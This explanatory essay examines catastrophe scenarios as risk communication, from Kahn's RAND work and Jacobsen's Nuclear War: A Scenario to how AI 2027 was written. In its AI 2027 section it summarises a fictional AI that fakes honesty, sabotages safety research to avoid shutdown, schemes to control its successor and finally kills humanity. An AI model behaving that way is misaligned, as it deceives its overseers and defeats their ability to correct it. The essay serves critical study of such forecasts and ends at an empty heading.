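# Catastrophe scenarios as risk communication, from Nuclear War: A Scenario to AI 2027

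## What a catastrophe scenario is and where the form came from

A catastrophe scenario is a detailed story of how a disaster that has not happened could come about. It often gives dates or clock times, and each event should follow plausibly from the one before. Military planners began using such stories in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. In recent years, people who study artificial intelligence have written them about humans losing control of advanced AI. Two scenarios that have reached a large audience are *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, and *AI 2027* (2025), by a small research group called the AI Futures Project.

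Catastrophe scenarios give writers a way to warn about events that nobody has seen. Someone warning a town about floods can show photographs of the last one, but neither nuclear war between nuclear-armed states nor the loss of control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, has left a record. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but Japan had none to fire back, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war since. Nobody has lost control of a superintelligence because nobody has built one yet.

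On their own, people seem to describe catastrophes vaguely. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults, and concluded that most people regarded nuclear war as a hypothetical event. When interviewers asked what it would be like, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("Nobody left") as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than about hurt people. Survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about the human misery. A telephone survey may invite short, general answers, as Fiske recognised, so the ratio itself deserves little weight. The contrast with the survivors is harder to attribute to the survey format. Scenario writers try to supply the concrete human detail that was scarce in these answers.

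### One false alarm, told five ways

Several kinds of writing are called scenarios, and an invented example helps to tell them apart. In this example, two nuclear powers are in a crisis at sea, and one receives a false warning from its own satellite that missiles have been launched from the other's territory.

Both countries have intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can reach another continent in roughly half an hour. Both rely on deterrence, the threat of unacceptable retaliation, to prevent an attack. An incoming strike might destroy missiles still in their silos, so each government also keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The president who receives the satellite report therefore has minutes to decide whether to believe it.

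A *scenario* turns this into a detailed, hypothetical sequence of events. For example, the report arrives at 2:04, the radar that could disprove it is down for repairs, an adviser insists that the silos are about to be destroyed, and at 2:19 the president orders a launch. The author claims that each step could happen, not that the whole sequence is more likely than any other.

A *scenario forecast* is its authors' best guess at what will happen, with dates and quantities that someone can check later. An author forecasting the false alarm would have to say what year the crisis happens and how long the alarm lasts. The author would probably also have the officers on duty spot the error, because the known false alarms of the Cold War ended without a launch. A story that ends in nuclear war can therefore be a good scenario but a poor forecast, and readers need to know which one the author is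 offering.

A *prescriptive scenario* shows what its authors think should happen, either to argue for a policy or to test it. In this version, the two governments have opened a joint warning centre some years earlier, an officer picks up a telephone at 2:05, and the alarm is over by 2:09. Writing this down raises awkward questions about the centre, such as why anyone would believe the person on the other end of the line. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a full-length example in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

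In a *tabletop exercise*, or wargame, a group of people receive the same satellite report, play the president, the advisers and the rival government, and respond to events as they unfold. Nobody fixes the ending beforehand, and the story depends on who is playing. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that such games are valuable because each player pursues the interests of an assigned role, so the story seldom depends on someone overlooking an obvious move.

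Last, a novelist could begin with the same satellite and make the radar fail to serve the plot. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguished forecasts from fiction by their purpose. In his view, most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, while a forecaster at least tries to guess what will happen. Readers can't tell the purpose from the text alone, and Kokotajlo's own team had a skilled writer rework *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging. But readers can check whether the authors committed to dates and numbers and published their reasoning.

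### Herman Kahn's artificial case histories

The strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues introduced scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Until then the word had meant the synopsis of a play or film. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the Air Force that some sequences of events could lead to much less bad outcomes than others. Kahn attached no probabilities to the paths.

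Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) introduced the general public to this way of thinking. The book grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, it contains a series of hypothetical wars, with casualty estimates and descriptions of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards. Kahn asked readers for "an unpleasant feat of imagination" in considering why and how such a war might begin, and whether a sane leader might ever judge it the least undesirable choice.

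One argument from the book, collected in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), shows why the order of events matters. If each side could lose most of its forces to a surprise attack, each has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too. A minor crisis or an accident might then set off what Kahn called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and two governments that both wanted peace could end up at war. Kahn concluded that a country should not rely solely on quick reaction to protect its missiles, because a force that looks "trigger-happy" makes the enemy more likely to shoot. This danger comes from the order of moves, so counting each side's warheads would not reveal it.

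Some years later, Kahn (1967) explained the method in *The Use of Scenarios*, writing that scenarios try to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Kahn gave seven reasons for using them. The last is the most relevant to nuclear war, since it says that scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" where real examples are scarce. Kahn also argued that scenarios make it harder for people to carry the present over into the future, which they do even when they know that the future will differ. Analysts who stay with abstractions tend to skip the details because no particular set seems worth the effort, but Kahn thought that even a few arbitrarily chosen cases were worth studying closely. A story can also combine matters that specialists usually treat separately, such as a leader's personality and the state of the armed forces. Kahn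 admitted that scenarios may oversimplify and may be no help with the possibilities they leave out.

Critics objected that scenarios could be so unrealistic as to mislead. Kahn replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that critics could hardly be certain how far a story departed from a future nobody knew. He added that history is full of sequences that "a man who knew no history might not believe". This is a reasonable defence of imagination, but it also removes the most obvious way to tell that a scenario was bad. If the author never said the events were likely, their failure to occur doesn't count against the scenario. Shuttleworth complained in *Closed System*, an early critique in the *New Left Review*, that Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions.

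Publishing such work was contentious too. In passages of *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that the Hudson Institute has republished, Kahn listed three basic objections: that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail and rationally, that the military or the government should do any such thinking in secret, and that the public should not see the results. Kahn became one of the models for the title character of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

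Studies of attack effects instead took the war as given and worked out what it would do. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which included a fictional account of Charlottesville, Virginia, after an attack alongside its estimates. Four years later the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues put forward the theory of nuclear winter, whose launch Powell (2023) describes in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. They calculated that smoke and dust from a 5,000-megaton war would cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and that surface temperatures would fall to -25°C. Sagan presented the result in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, before it appeared in a scientific journal. Three weeks after the *Parade* article, the television film *The Day After* dramatized a nuclear attack for American viewers. The precision of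 figures like Sagan's depends on the assumed attack, and Kahn had already warned that nobody could accurately calculate how widely the results of a real attack might vary.

Meanwhile, business planners gave the word a different meaning. In the 1970s, planners at General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell, who had approached Kahn for advice, began to use "scenario" for an alternative future state, regardless of the steps that led to it. Millett reports that the General Electric team drew up four futures for the American consumer market and the Shell team two for international oil. This usage is still common in government. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to test their policies. In *Defining scenario* (2019), Spaniol and Rowland reviewed the scholarly literature and found less confusion over the term than its users often allege. In their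 account, scenarios come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another, and by that standard a single story of catastrophe would hardly qualify. Such a story belongs to Kahn's older tradition, which focuses on the steps that lead to an outcome.

### Written AI futures

Writers on AI again described a path to catastrophe, and some of them, unlike Kahn, were willing to predict. Two terms recur in their stories. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence.

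In June 2021 AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop for writing "plausible future histories". According to the announcement, Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021), participants would draft a history, read one another's drafts, criticise the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise and repeat. The histories didn't need literary merit. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the wider purpose was to check that abstract views about AI, including extinction and supposedly safe outcomes, have plausible concrete versions. Writers were to keep revising until complaints about realism died down. An end to complaints shows only that the commenters have run out of objections, and the organisers acknowledged that they had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection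 of stories.

Kokotajlo recalled in Sun's interview that participants interpreted the task differently. Some wrote about a character's day in 2035, while others began in the present and attached dates to events. Kokotajlo took the second approach, which produced *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as having happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He observed that most stories "are written backwards," with the author arranging events to reach a known ending.

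Kahn's definition permits that, since it refers to a "situation envisaged". But in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn contrasted an extrapolative approach, which extends present tendencies forward, with a normative one, which starts from a future to reach or avoid and asks what events might lead there. He usually preferred to extrapolate. A writer who works back from a nuclear war to warn about it and one who works back from a safe outcome to plan for it are both taking the normative approach, so Kahn's division only partly matches the newer one between forecasts and prescriptive scenarios.

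Writing forwards removes one source of bias but leaves plenty of guesswork. Kokotajlo reported that he had to invent many details, and that at several points he kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He predicted in the essay that it would quickly diverge from events, but he also invited anyone who held the errors against him to produce something equally detailed from 2021 that turned out more accurate, a comparison Kahn's scenarios never exposed him to.

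### From assumptions to a decision

A scenario can change what a government does only through a sequence of steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. The author makes assumptions about how the world works and builds a story on them. A reader judges how likely and how serious the events in the story are. That judgement may change what the reader believes about the danger in general, and this belief may lead to a decision, such as a vote, a donation or a new rule for missile crews.

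In the false-alarm story, the author may be wrong that one satellite's report would reach the president. Even if the assumptions are careful, the way the story is told may hide them. A story has to follow a single path, and as the AI Futures Project notes, it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", so readers cannot easily tell which events the author is sure of. A reader may then mistake a vivid step for a probable one, or reject the whole story over one silly detail. Another reader may find every step convincing and still not change their opinion of nuclear weapons.

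People who believe a risk is real may also still not act on it. In the surveys that Fiske reviewed, 77 percent of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet most wrote no letters, joined no organisation and signed no petition, and Fiske found no evidence that they expected such efforts to have consequences. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a bare probability does not tell them how their own choices would change the outcome. They also point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, because such a war is plausible and its consequences would be grave.

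## How Jacobsen built Nuclear War: A Scenario

Annie Jacobsen had written six books about American military and intelligence programmes before she began asking officials what would happen if deterrence failed. She recalled in Mechanic's *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’* (2024) that she thought of the question during Donald Trump's first presidency, while watching commanders of the American nuclear forces discuss the dangers on television. The book came out in March 2024. In *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*, a review for the Arms Control Association, Collina (2024) quotes her aim of demonstrating "just how horrifying a nuclear war would be" and so starting a public conversation. She told Mechanic that she wanted ordinary readers to be able to "rip through it in a night", because she thinks change is possible only if people know about the danger.

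The story has a day and a time, 3:03 in the afternoon on 30 March, but no year, so nobody can check it as a forecast. But Jacobsen did make one prediction when she told Mechanic that a nuclear war is a sequence of events which, once it starts, "almost certainly will not stop". One plausible story is enough to show that a war could spread in this way, but she needs evidence that other sequences of events would have the same outcome to show that it almost certainly would. Much of the argument about the book is over whether she has that evidence.

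### From one missile to the general exchange

North Korea fires a single intercontinental missile with a one-megaton warhead at Washington. Jacobsen gives no reason for the attack. American satellites detect the missile's exhaust in less than a second, and within a minute analysts know the missile is heading for the East Coast. According to Collina, whose review gives the main times, officials inform the president 3 minutes and 15 seconds after the launch. At 9 minutes the United States tries to hit the warhead in space with four interceptors, missiles that destroy a target by colliding with it, but all four miss.

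The president now has about six minutes to choose from a book of prepared attack plans, and is the only person in the chain of command who has never rehearsed the decision. Military advisers press for immediate retaliation, while the secretary of defence wants to contact Moscow and Beijing first. Secret Service agents interrupt the argument and drag the president to a helicopter. Meanwhile, a North Korean submarine has fired a second missile, which destroys the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. At 23 minutes, the president orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads. Fifty are on Minuteman III missiles in silos, and eight submarine missiles carry the other 32.

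At 33 minutes the first North Korean warhead destroys the Pentagon and much of Washington. The president has parachuted out of the helicopter and lies injured in the woods, out of contact. The American Minuteman missiles have to cross Russia to reach North Korea, and Russia's Tundra early-warning satellites greatly overcount them. At 41 minutes Russian commanders believe a massive attack is heading for Russia. A senior American officer reaches a Russian general, who says the president should have called by now and hangs up.

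Russia fires about 1,000 warheads. Before they land, the United States launches nearly everything it has left at Russia, and North Korea sets off a weapon high above America. The weapon's electromagnetic pulse wrecks the power grid. The war is over 72 minutes after the first launch. Nuclear winter follows, harvests fail, and about 5 billion people die.

Jacobsen's plot does not quite match her own account of American policy. She told Mechanic that the United States launches on warning and does not wait "to absorb a nuclear blow", yet her president gives the order only after the warhead has hit California. Collina notes that this is not strictly launch on warning, although the president feels the same pressure to act quickly. Peter Huessy of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies disputes her description of the policy in Global Security Review's *Annie Jacobsen Gets It Wrong about Nuclear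 Deterrence*. He writes that the United States keeps the option of launching under attack, but that nothing obliges a president to use it.

### What each step rests on

Jacobsen drew on declassified documents and interviews with 46 named sources and dozens more who spoke on background. She told Politico that she had tried various scenarios on these people to find "the most plausible", a remark reprinted in Reason's mostly hostile review, *Nuclear War*. Three of them especially shaped the plot: Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first thermonuclear bomb; William Perry, a former secretary of defence; and Glen McDuff, a retired weapons engineer who runs the classified museum at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

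| Time after launch | Event | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | North Korea attacks Washington for no stated reason | Jacobsen's choice, after Garwin described such an attack as his greatest fear |
| First minute | Satellites detect the launch | Documents and interviews about real warning systems |
| 9 minutes | Four interceptors miss | Congressional reports and interviews for the success rate; Jacobsen's choice for the outcome |
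| 10 to 23 minutes | An unprepared president comes under pressure to decide | Interviews with former officials and a line in Ronald Reagan's memoir |
| 23 minutes | The president orders 82 warheads onto North Korea | Jacobsen's choice of weapons; the Minuteman's range then dictates the route over Russia |
| 33 minutes | One warhead destroys Washington | Physics, from a government handbook on weapon effects and from McDuff |
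| 41 minutes | Russia believes that it is under attack | Interviews about faulty satellites; Jacobsen's choice that commanders trust them |
| By 72 minutes | Russia and the United States fire nearly everything | Declassified war plans, a 1983 war game and interviews |
| The following years | Famine kills about 5 billion people | Climate modelling |

Jacobsen's evidence is strongest on equipment and physical effects. When the Army would not give her an official flight time for a missile from Russia to the United States, she found one, 26 minutes and 40 seconds, in the personal papers of physicist Herbert York. An early draft had two interceptors, which she changed to four after a general explained that crews would not have time to fire one and see whether it hit before firing another.

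Her evidence about how people would behave is weaker, because it is largely what former officials expect. Leon Panetta, who was White House chief of staff and then CIA director before becoming secretary of defence, told her that presidents mostly think about domestic matters, and that he had not felt the weight of nuclear command until he reached the Pentagon. When she asked McDuff whether someone in the chain of command might refuse an order, he suggested that she would have better odds playing the lottery. It is hard to imagine better-informed witnesses, but Huessy reasonably complains that many of them left office long ago. He traces the six-minute deadline to a passing remark in Reagan's memoir and to Perry's belief that a president "will not wait".

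The deadline matters because little else in the plot requires the president to decide so quickly. The usual reason to hurry is that an attack could destroy missiles in their silos, but a single warhead heading for Washington cannot do much damage to several hundred silos spread across the northern plains. Collina imagines the same attack with the president first flown somewhere remote, then deciding as information arrives.

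Jacobsen also chose how Russia reacts. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and judged it false. Jacobsen's Russian commander believes a faulty warning, though his situation is worse than Petrov's because American missiles really are in the air and warheads have exploded in California and Washington. Interviews can establish that Russia's Tundra satellites are unreliable, but not how a frightened officer would interpret their data on that day.

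### The clock and the history lessons

Jacobsen divides the war into three parts of 24 minutes and refers to the characters only by their jobs. The narrative moves between bunkers, radar stations, the White House and the power plant, and since the reader knows roughly when the missile will land, every conversation uses up time that the characters need. Ragland, in *Nuclear War*, a review for the US Air Force's Air University, thought that this structure captured the speed and disorientation of a real crisis. It also makes the story difficult to doubt, because a reader who wonders whether the secretary of defence would really be in that helicopter has to stop reading to think about it, which the pace discourages.

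Jacobsen interrupts the countdown with nine short history passages on subjects such as deterrence, submarines and radiation sickness. The one about the president's briefcase, which holds the attack plans, comes at about the point where an aide opens it. Jacobsen explains that an American scientist visited a NATO base in 1959 and found a lone soldier guarding nuclear bombs, which led to electronic locks and eventually to the rule that only the president can authorise their use. When the fictional scene resumes, the reader knows that the briefcase is real and why it exists. Before the countdown starts, she also describes the American war plan of 1960, which planners expected to kill about 600 million people. Readers who know that real officials approved such a plan are less inclined to object when fictional officials order something smaller.

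Jacobsen's method is risky because it mixes documented fact and invention in the same urgent voice. About 610 endnotes give sources for the facts, and the word "scenario" recurs throughout the text. Reason's reviewer came to read it as "a merciful reminder" that none of this had happened. But a reader who checks the notes and finds sources for the satellites, the briefcase and the interceptors may trust the plot as well.

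Critics disagreed about the style. In a review quoted on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, the *Telegraph*'s critic complained about "pulp-thrillerish one-sentence paragraphs" but also found the book an accessible compendium of unsettling facts. Jacobsen evidently thinks the form works, since she used it again for *Biological War: A Scenario*, which came out in July 2026. *Annie Jacobsen's 'Biological War' Is Coming to TV* (Eddy, 2026) reports that a producer had already acquired the book for television by then.

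### Objections and replies

Several reviewers questioned the book's opening, a surprise attack by North Korea. According to Reason's reviewer, the closest the book comes to a motive is the North Korean leader's resentment of a satellite photograph that shows his country dark and South Korea brightly lit. The reviewer doubted that a man with a taste for French wine and Swiss cheese would trade them for a hole in the ground. Ard (2024), a retired CIA officer who reviewed the book for the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, thought the premise technically plausible but judged that the North Korean leadership "still seems more committed to survival than national suicide". Ard added that such an attack would mean an intelligence failure of the highest order.

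Jacobsen defends the unexplained attack by citing Garwin, who told her that he had always most feared a leader who would launch "for reasons no one would ever know". Collina also defends her, conceding that the attack may be very unlikely but arguing that deterrence depends on things no one controls, including the sanity of a few leaders. This seems a fair reply if the book is about what follows an attack, since a warhead does the same damage whatever the motive, but it doesn't show that such an attack is likely. Jacobsen could also have begun with an attack that had a motive. Bunk's *Slave to the Bomb* lists occasions on which American presidents considered using nuclear weapons first, including Truman in Korea and Nixon in Vietnam, and its reviewer finds them more frightening than anything in her plot.

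The flight path over Russia is a more serious problem, because without it Russia would have no American missiles overhead to mistake for an attack. Critics ask why planners who know about this danger would not use submarines, whose missiles can reach North Korea by another route. A reader commenting on Huessy's article found support for this objection in a note in the book, which cites an article saying that submarines and bombers "would be the primary attackers" against North Korea. The cited article also says that submarines could fire about 200 warheads within roughly 15 minutes of an order.

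Collina replies that people make bad decisions all the time, especially in a crisis, and that this may be Jacobsen's point. The reply is unconvincing because the president in her book doesn't improvise the strike. He picks it from a list that officers prepared calmly in advance, so the mistake would have to be theirs. The real list is secret, so Jacobsen may be right about what is on it, but the evidence in her own notes tends to suggest otherwise.

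The two governments in the scenario also fail to talk to each other. Ragland objects that states have developed back channels and crisis signals to prevent this, and that Jacobsen leaves little room for them. I think she has a stronger case here than on the flight path.

Ard, who is sceptical elsewhere, found the miscommunication plausible and noted that it would be hard to rush a president to safety and run a war at the same time. Jacobsen told Mechanic that communication between leaders is "really the only solution for any of this", so the failed call is part of her warning. But the plot depends on a missing president, an unhelpful Russian general and no other working channel, all within about ten minutes.

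Ragland objects more broadly that every safeguard fails in turn. He calls the story a worst case, while Jacobsen calls it the most plausible one. He worries that its determinism will lead readers to see nuclear war as inevitable when it is preventable. He also finds that she leaves out most of the legal checks, consultation between agencies and involvement of allies that would be part of a real decision.

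Jacobsen replies that a lieutenant general who had run such scenarios for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, read the book before publication, and that nobody who does this work has disputed her choices. Such readers can confirm that each step could happen, but this doesn't show that the steps would happen together, and every extra condition makes the whole sequence less likely. She also cites Proud Prophet, a two-week war game that the Reagan administration held in 1983. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who took part, has written that however the war began, it always ended in the worst way.

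Proud Prophet is Jacobsen's best evidence for the claim that a nuclear war would almost certainly not stop, because the players tried several ways a war could begin. But it was a single exercise more than forty years ago, and she says that 95 percent of the declassified pages she printed are blacked out. Huessy argues that designers build war games to explore particular questions, and that people in the field do not treat the results as predictions. The game gives some reason to fear escalation, but not enough to conclude that a nuclear war would almost certainly not stop.

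Critics with quite different views complained that Jacobsen attacks deterrence and offers nothing in its place. The *New York Times* reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, asked, "What is her Plan B?" Ard and Ragland made the same criticism, and Ard added that American defences, though flawed, might still be good enough to discourage a surprise attack. Jacobsen has said she did not want to leave her "lane as a journalist and as a storyteller".

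Collina excuses Jacobsen and proposes some policies himself. He would retire the silo-based missiles, or at least forbid their use on any route over a nuclear-armed country that is not the target. Either change would remove the flight over Russia from the plot. He also wants Congress to share the decision to launch a first strike, which might prevent some other war but would make no difference in this one, where the United States is retaliating. A scenario is useful for working out which proposals would have interrupted the sequence of events, and readers can do this themselves.

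### A House of Dynamite and the interceptors

Krajewski (2026), in *Po perfekcyjnej trylogii science fiction i nowym Bondzie, ten reżyser nakręci film*, reports that Denis Villeneuve still plans to direct the adaptation of Jacobsen's book after his James Bond film, and that shooting is unlikely to begin before 2029. Kathryn Bigelow, who had hoped to adapt the book, instead made *A House of Dynamite* (2025), written by Noah Oppenheim. In it, a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, two interceptors fail to stop it, and the secretary of defence is furious to learn that 50 billion dollars has bought "a coin toss".

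Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025) revealed an internal memo of 16 October in which staff at the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real interceptors, called the film inaccurate. According to the Japan Times (2025), which carried the same story, the memo's stated purpose was to make sure the agency's leaders were not "surprised" when the subject came up. The staff wrote that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Oppenheim answered that the film's portrayal is accurate.

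The public record is closer to the film. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) counted 10 successful intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999. A later Missile Defense Agency fact sheet gives 12 in 19, two more successes from one more attempt, so even the official total depends on how tests are counted. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* describes the most recent test, in December 2023, when an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile. Adding that test to the agency's total gives 13 in 20, or 65 percent. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator who wrote to the Pentagon demanding the data behind the memo, cites an American Physical Society figure of 55 percent for the same number of tests.

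Part of the difference comes from disagreements over what counts as a hit. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, explains that in a 2006 test the interceptor struck only a "glancing blow". The agency scored it as a hit, but the Pentagon's independent testing office recorded that the target had survived. Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the agency's perfect record over the decade comes from just three tests. A system that hit 55 percent of the time would hit three in a row about once in every six tries. The newer interceptors may well be better, but three tests are too few to show it.

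The chance that interception fails depends heavily on the hit rate assumed. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, independently of the others, the film's two will both miss about 20 percent of the time and Jacobsen's four will all miss about 4 percent of the time. At 65 percent, those chances fall to about 12 and 1.5 percent. At 100 percent, none would miss. The film's failed interception is therefore quite believable at the two lower rates, while the book's is unlikely.

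However, the interceptors are unlikely to fail independently. They share designs and can share faults, and Grego reports that no test has included decoys or other countermeasures that would seriously challenge the system. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next three. Jacobsen's missile releases decoys, while the film's missile appears to have none, an omission Grego considers unrealistically easy on the defence. Jacobsen's four misses are therefore more likely than 4 percent, but nobody can say how much more likely, because the relevant tests have not taken place.

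In the film, a successful interception would save Chicago and end the crisis. In the book, the submarine's missile would still destroy the power plant in California, and the president might still order retaliation. But Washington would be standing, the president would not have to jump out of a helicopter, and someone could telephone Moscow while the Minutemen were in the air. How believable the failed call is, some thirty minutes later, therefore depends partly on the interceptors' success rate.

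Even if people agreed on the number, they could still disagree about policy. According to the memo, as reported by Slayton on the military news site Task & Purpose, the film "reinforces" the need for missile defence because it shows that deterrence can fail. Grego, responding to the same scene of two interceptors missing, warned against concluding that spending a little more on them would make anyone safe, and called for arms control negotiations with Russia.

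## How AI 2027 was written

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* as a website in April 2025 and called the story their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive and what would follow. Annie Jacobsen gave her nuclear war a day and a time but no year, whereas they put the year in the title. Readers could therefore ask where the date came from and how firmly the authors believed in it, and the answers to both questions were awkward.

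### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is a few months ahead of its rivals and wants to use AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China has far fewer advanced chips, so in mid-2026 its leader starts to merge the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the huge file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

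After the theft, each model does more of the work of building the next one. In March 2027, Agent-3 is better than any human at coding, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which make a year's progress on algorithms every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it has learned to look honest while pursuing other goals, such as continuing its research and avoiding shutdown. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as though it had been sabotaging the work. Their memo reaches the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4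 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

The website offers two endings. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who wrote much of the story, summarised them in Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the race ending, which the authors think likelier, the committee carries on and Agent-4 builds the successor it wanted. AIs spread through the government and the economy, and robots build more robots. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments agree to run AIs that combine the goals of their two countries' systems, not knowing that both systems are misaligned. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

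In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its short lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The new system turns out to be aligned, although nobody has had time to make sure, and humans survive, but most have little say in what happens next. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for readability, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that power would by default pass to fewer than a hundred technology executives and American officials.

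### More than a year of drafts

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined them mid-year. They wrote chronologically, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started over. Kokotajlo guessed in *forecasts vs. fiction* that his 2021 essay had taken him two months at half-time, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

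The hardest part to write was 2027, when the AIs in the story become better than people at most things. The authors compare it to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. When they reached that year, they paused to run tabletop exercises, about 25 over the whole project, and then returned to the draft with ideas from the games. They considered writing up one of the games as the scenario but decided against it.

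At the end of December 2024 they sent a draft to a large group of readers. More than 100 people commented over the course of the project, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens more in technical work. Comments can catch mistakes, but the number of commenters doesn't measure how many found the story convincing. Alexander, who had been volunteering part-time since October, rewrote several drafts, including the last, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the story's success. Alexander has been careful to say that the forecast itself isn't his.

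Lifland gave Filan an example of why it is hard to write a scenario by making a best guess at each step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will write a story in which it never happens, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Including one makes the story more realistic, but critics can then call that event absurd.

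Lifland now thinks the team probably included too few. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, makes the same criticism and calls the story "unrealistically smooth".

The authors wrote the race ending first and say they weren't aiming for it. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. For the slowdown, they started from an outcome in which humans were still in control and had to find events that would lead to it, which is close to what Herman Kahn called a normative approach. They tried to write a much longer slowdown, in case a few months wasn't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't come up with one they believed. They insist that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

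### Models and guesses

Five supplements, on computing power, security, timelines, takeoff and the goals that AIs might have, accompany the story and shaped it to very different degrees. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, produced most of the computing forecast early on, and the authors used its numbers directly in the story. They chose the AIs' goals by listing several possibilities and picking the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalls giving it only a 10 or 20 percent chance. The takeoff forecast helped them space the milestones between the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The timelines forecast came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so it mainly explained a date already in the story.

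AI 2027 warns that its story is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. For 2025 and 2026, it could extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI begins to speed up AI research noticeably in 2027, so progress no longer follows those lines. The final climb takes about a year in the story, but AI 2027 says it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

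None of the supplements covers elections, public opinion or Chinese politics. In the story, JD Vance, who later said he had read AI 2027, wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction* that he wasn't confident Vance would even run. The team had asked policy people in Washington what they expected, found that nobody knew, and "just picked the best guess". He also recalled that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law, was enacted in an earlier draft.

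China's part in the plot mixes technical estimates with guesses about what a few people would choose. AI 2027 gives China about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and has the thieves copy Agent-2 from some 25 servers in under two hours. A specialist in chips or computer security could dispute these figures. The guesses include the Chinese leader's change of heart about AI and the decision to steal Agent-2 instead of waiting for a better model. They matter at least as much as the figures, since without the theft DeepCent would probably not be so close behind when the committee meets. AI 2027 doesn't distinguish the guesses from the estimates, and it states OpenBrain's net approval rating of minus 35 percent as confidently as the chip counts.

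### The timelines model

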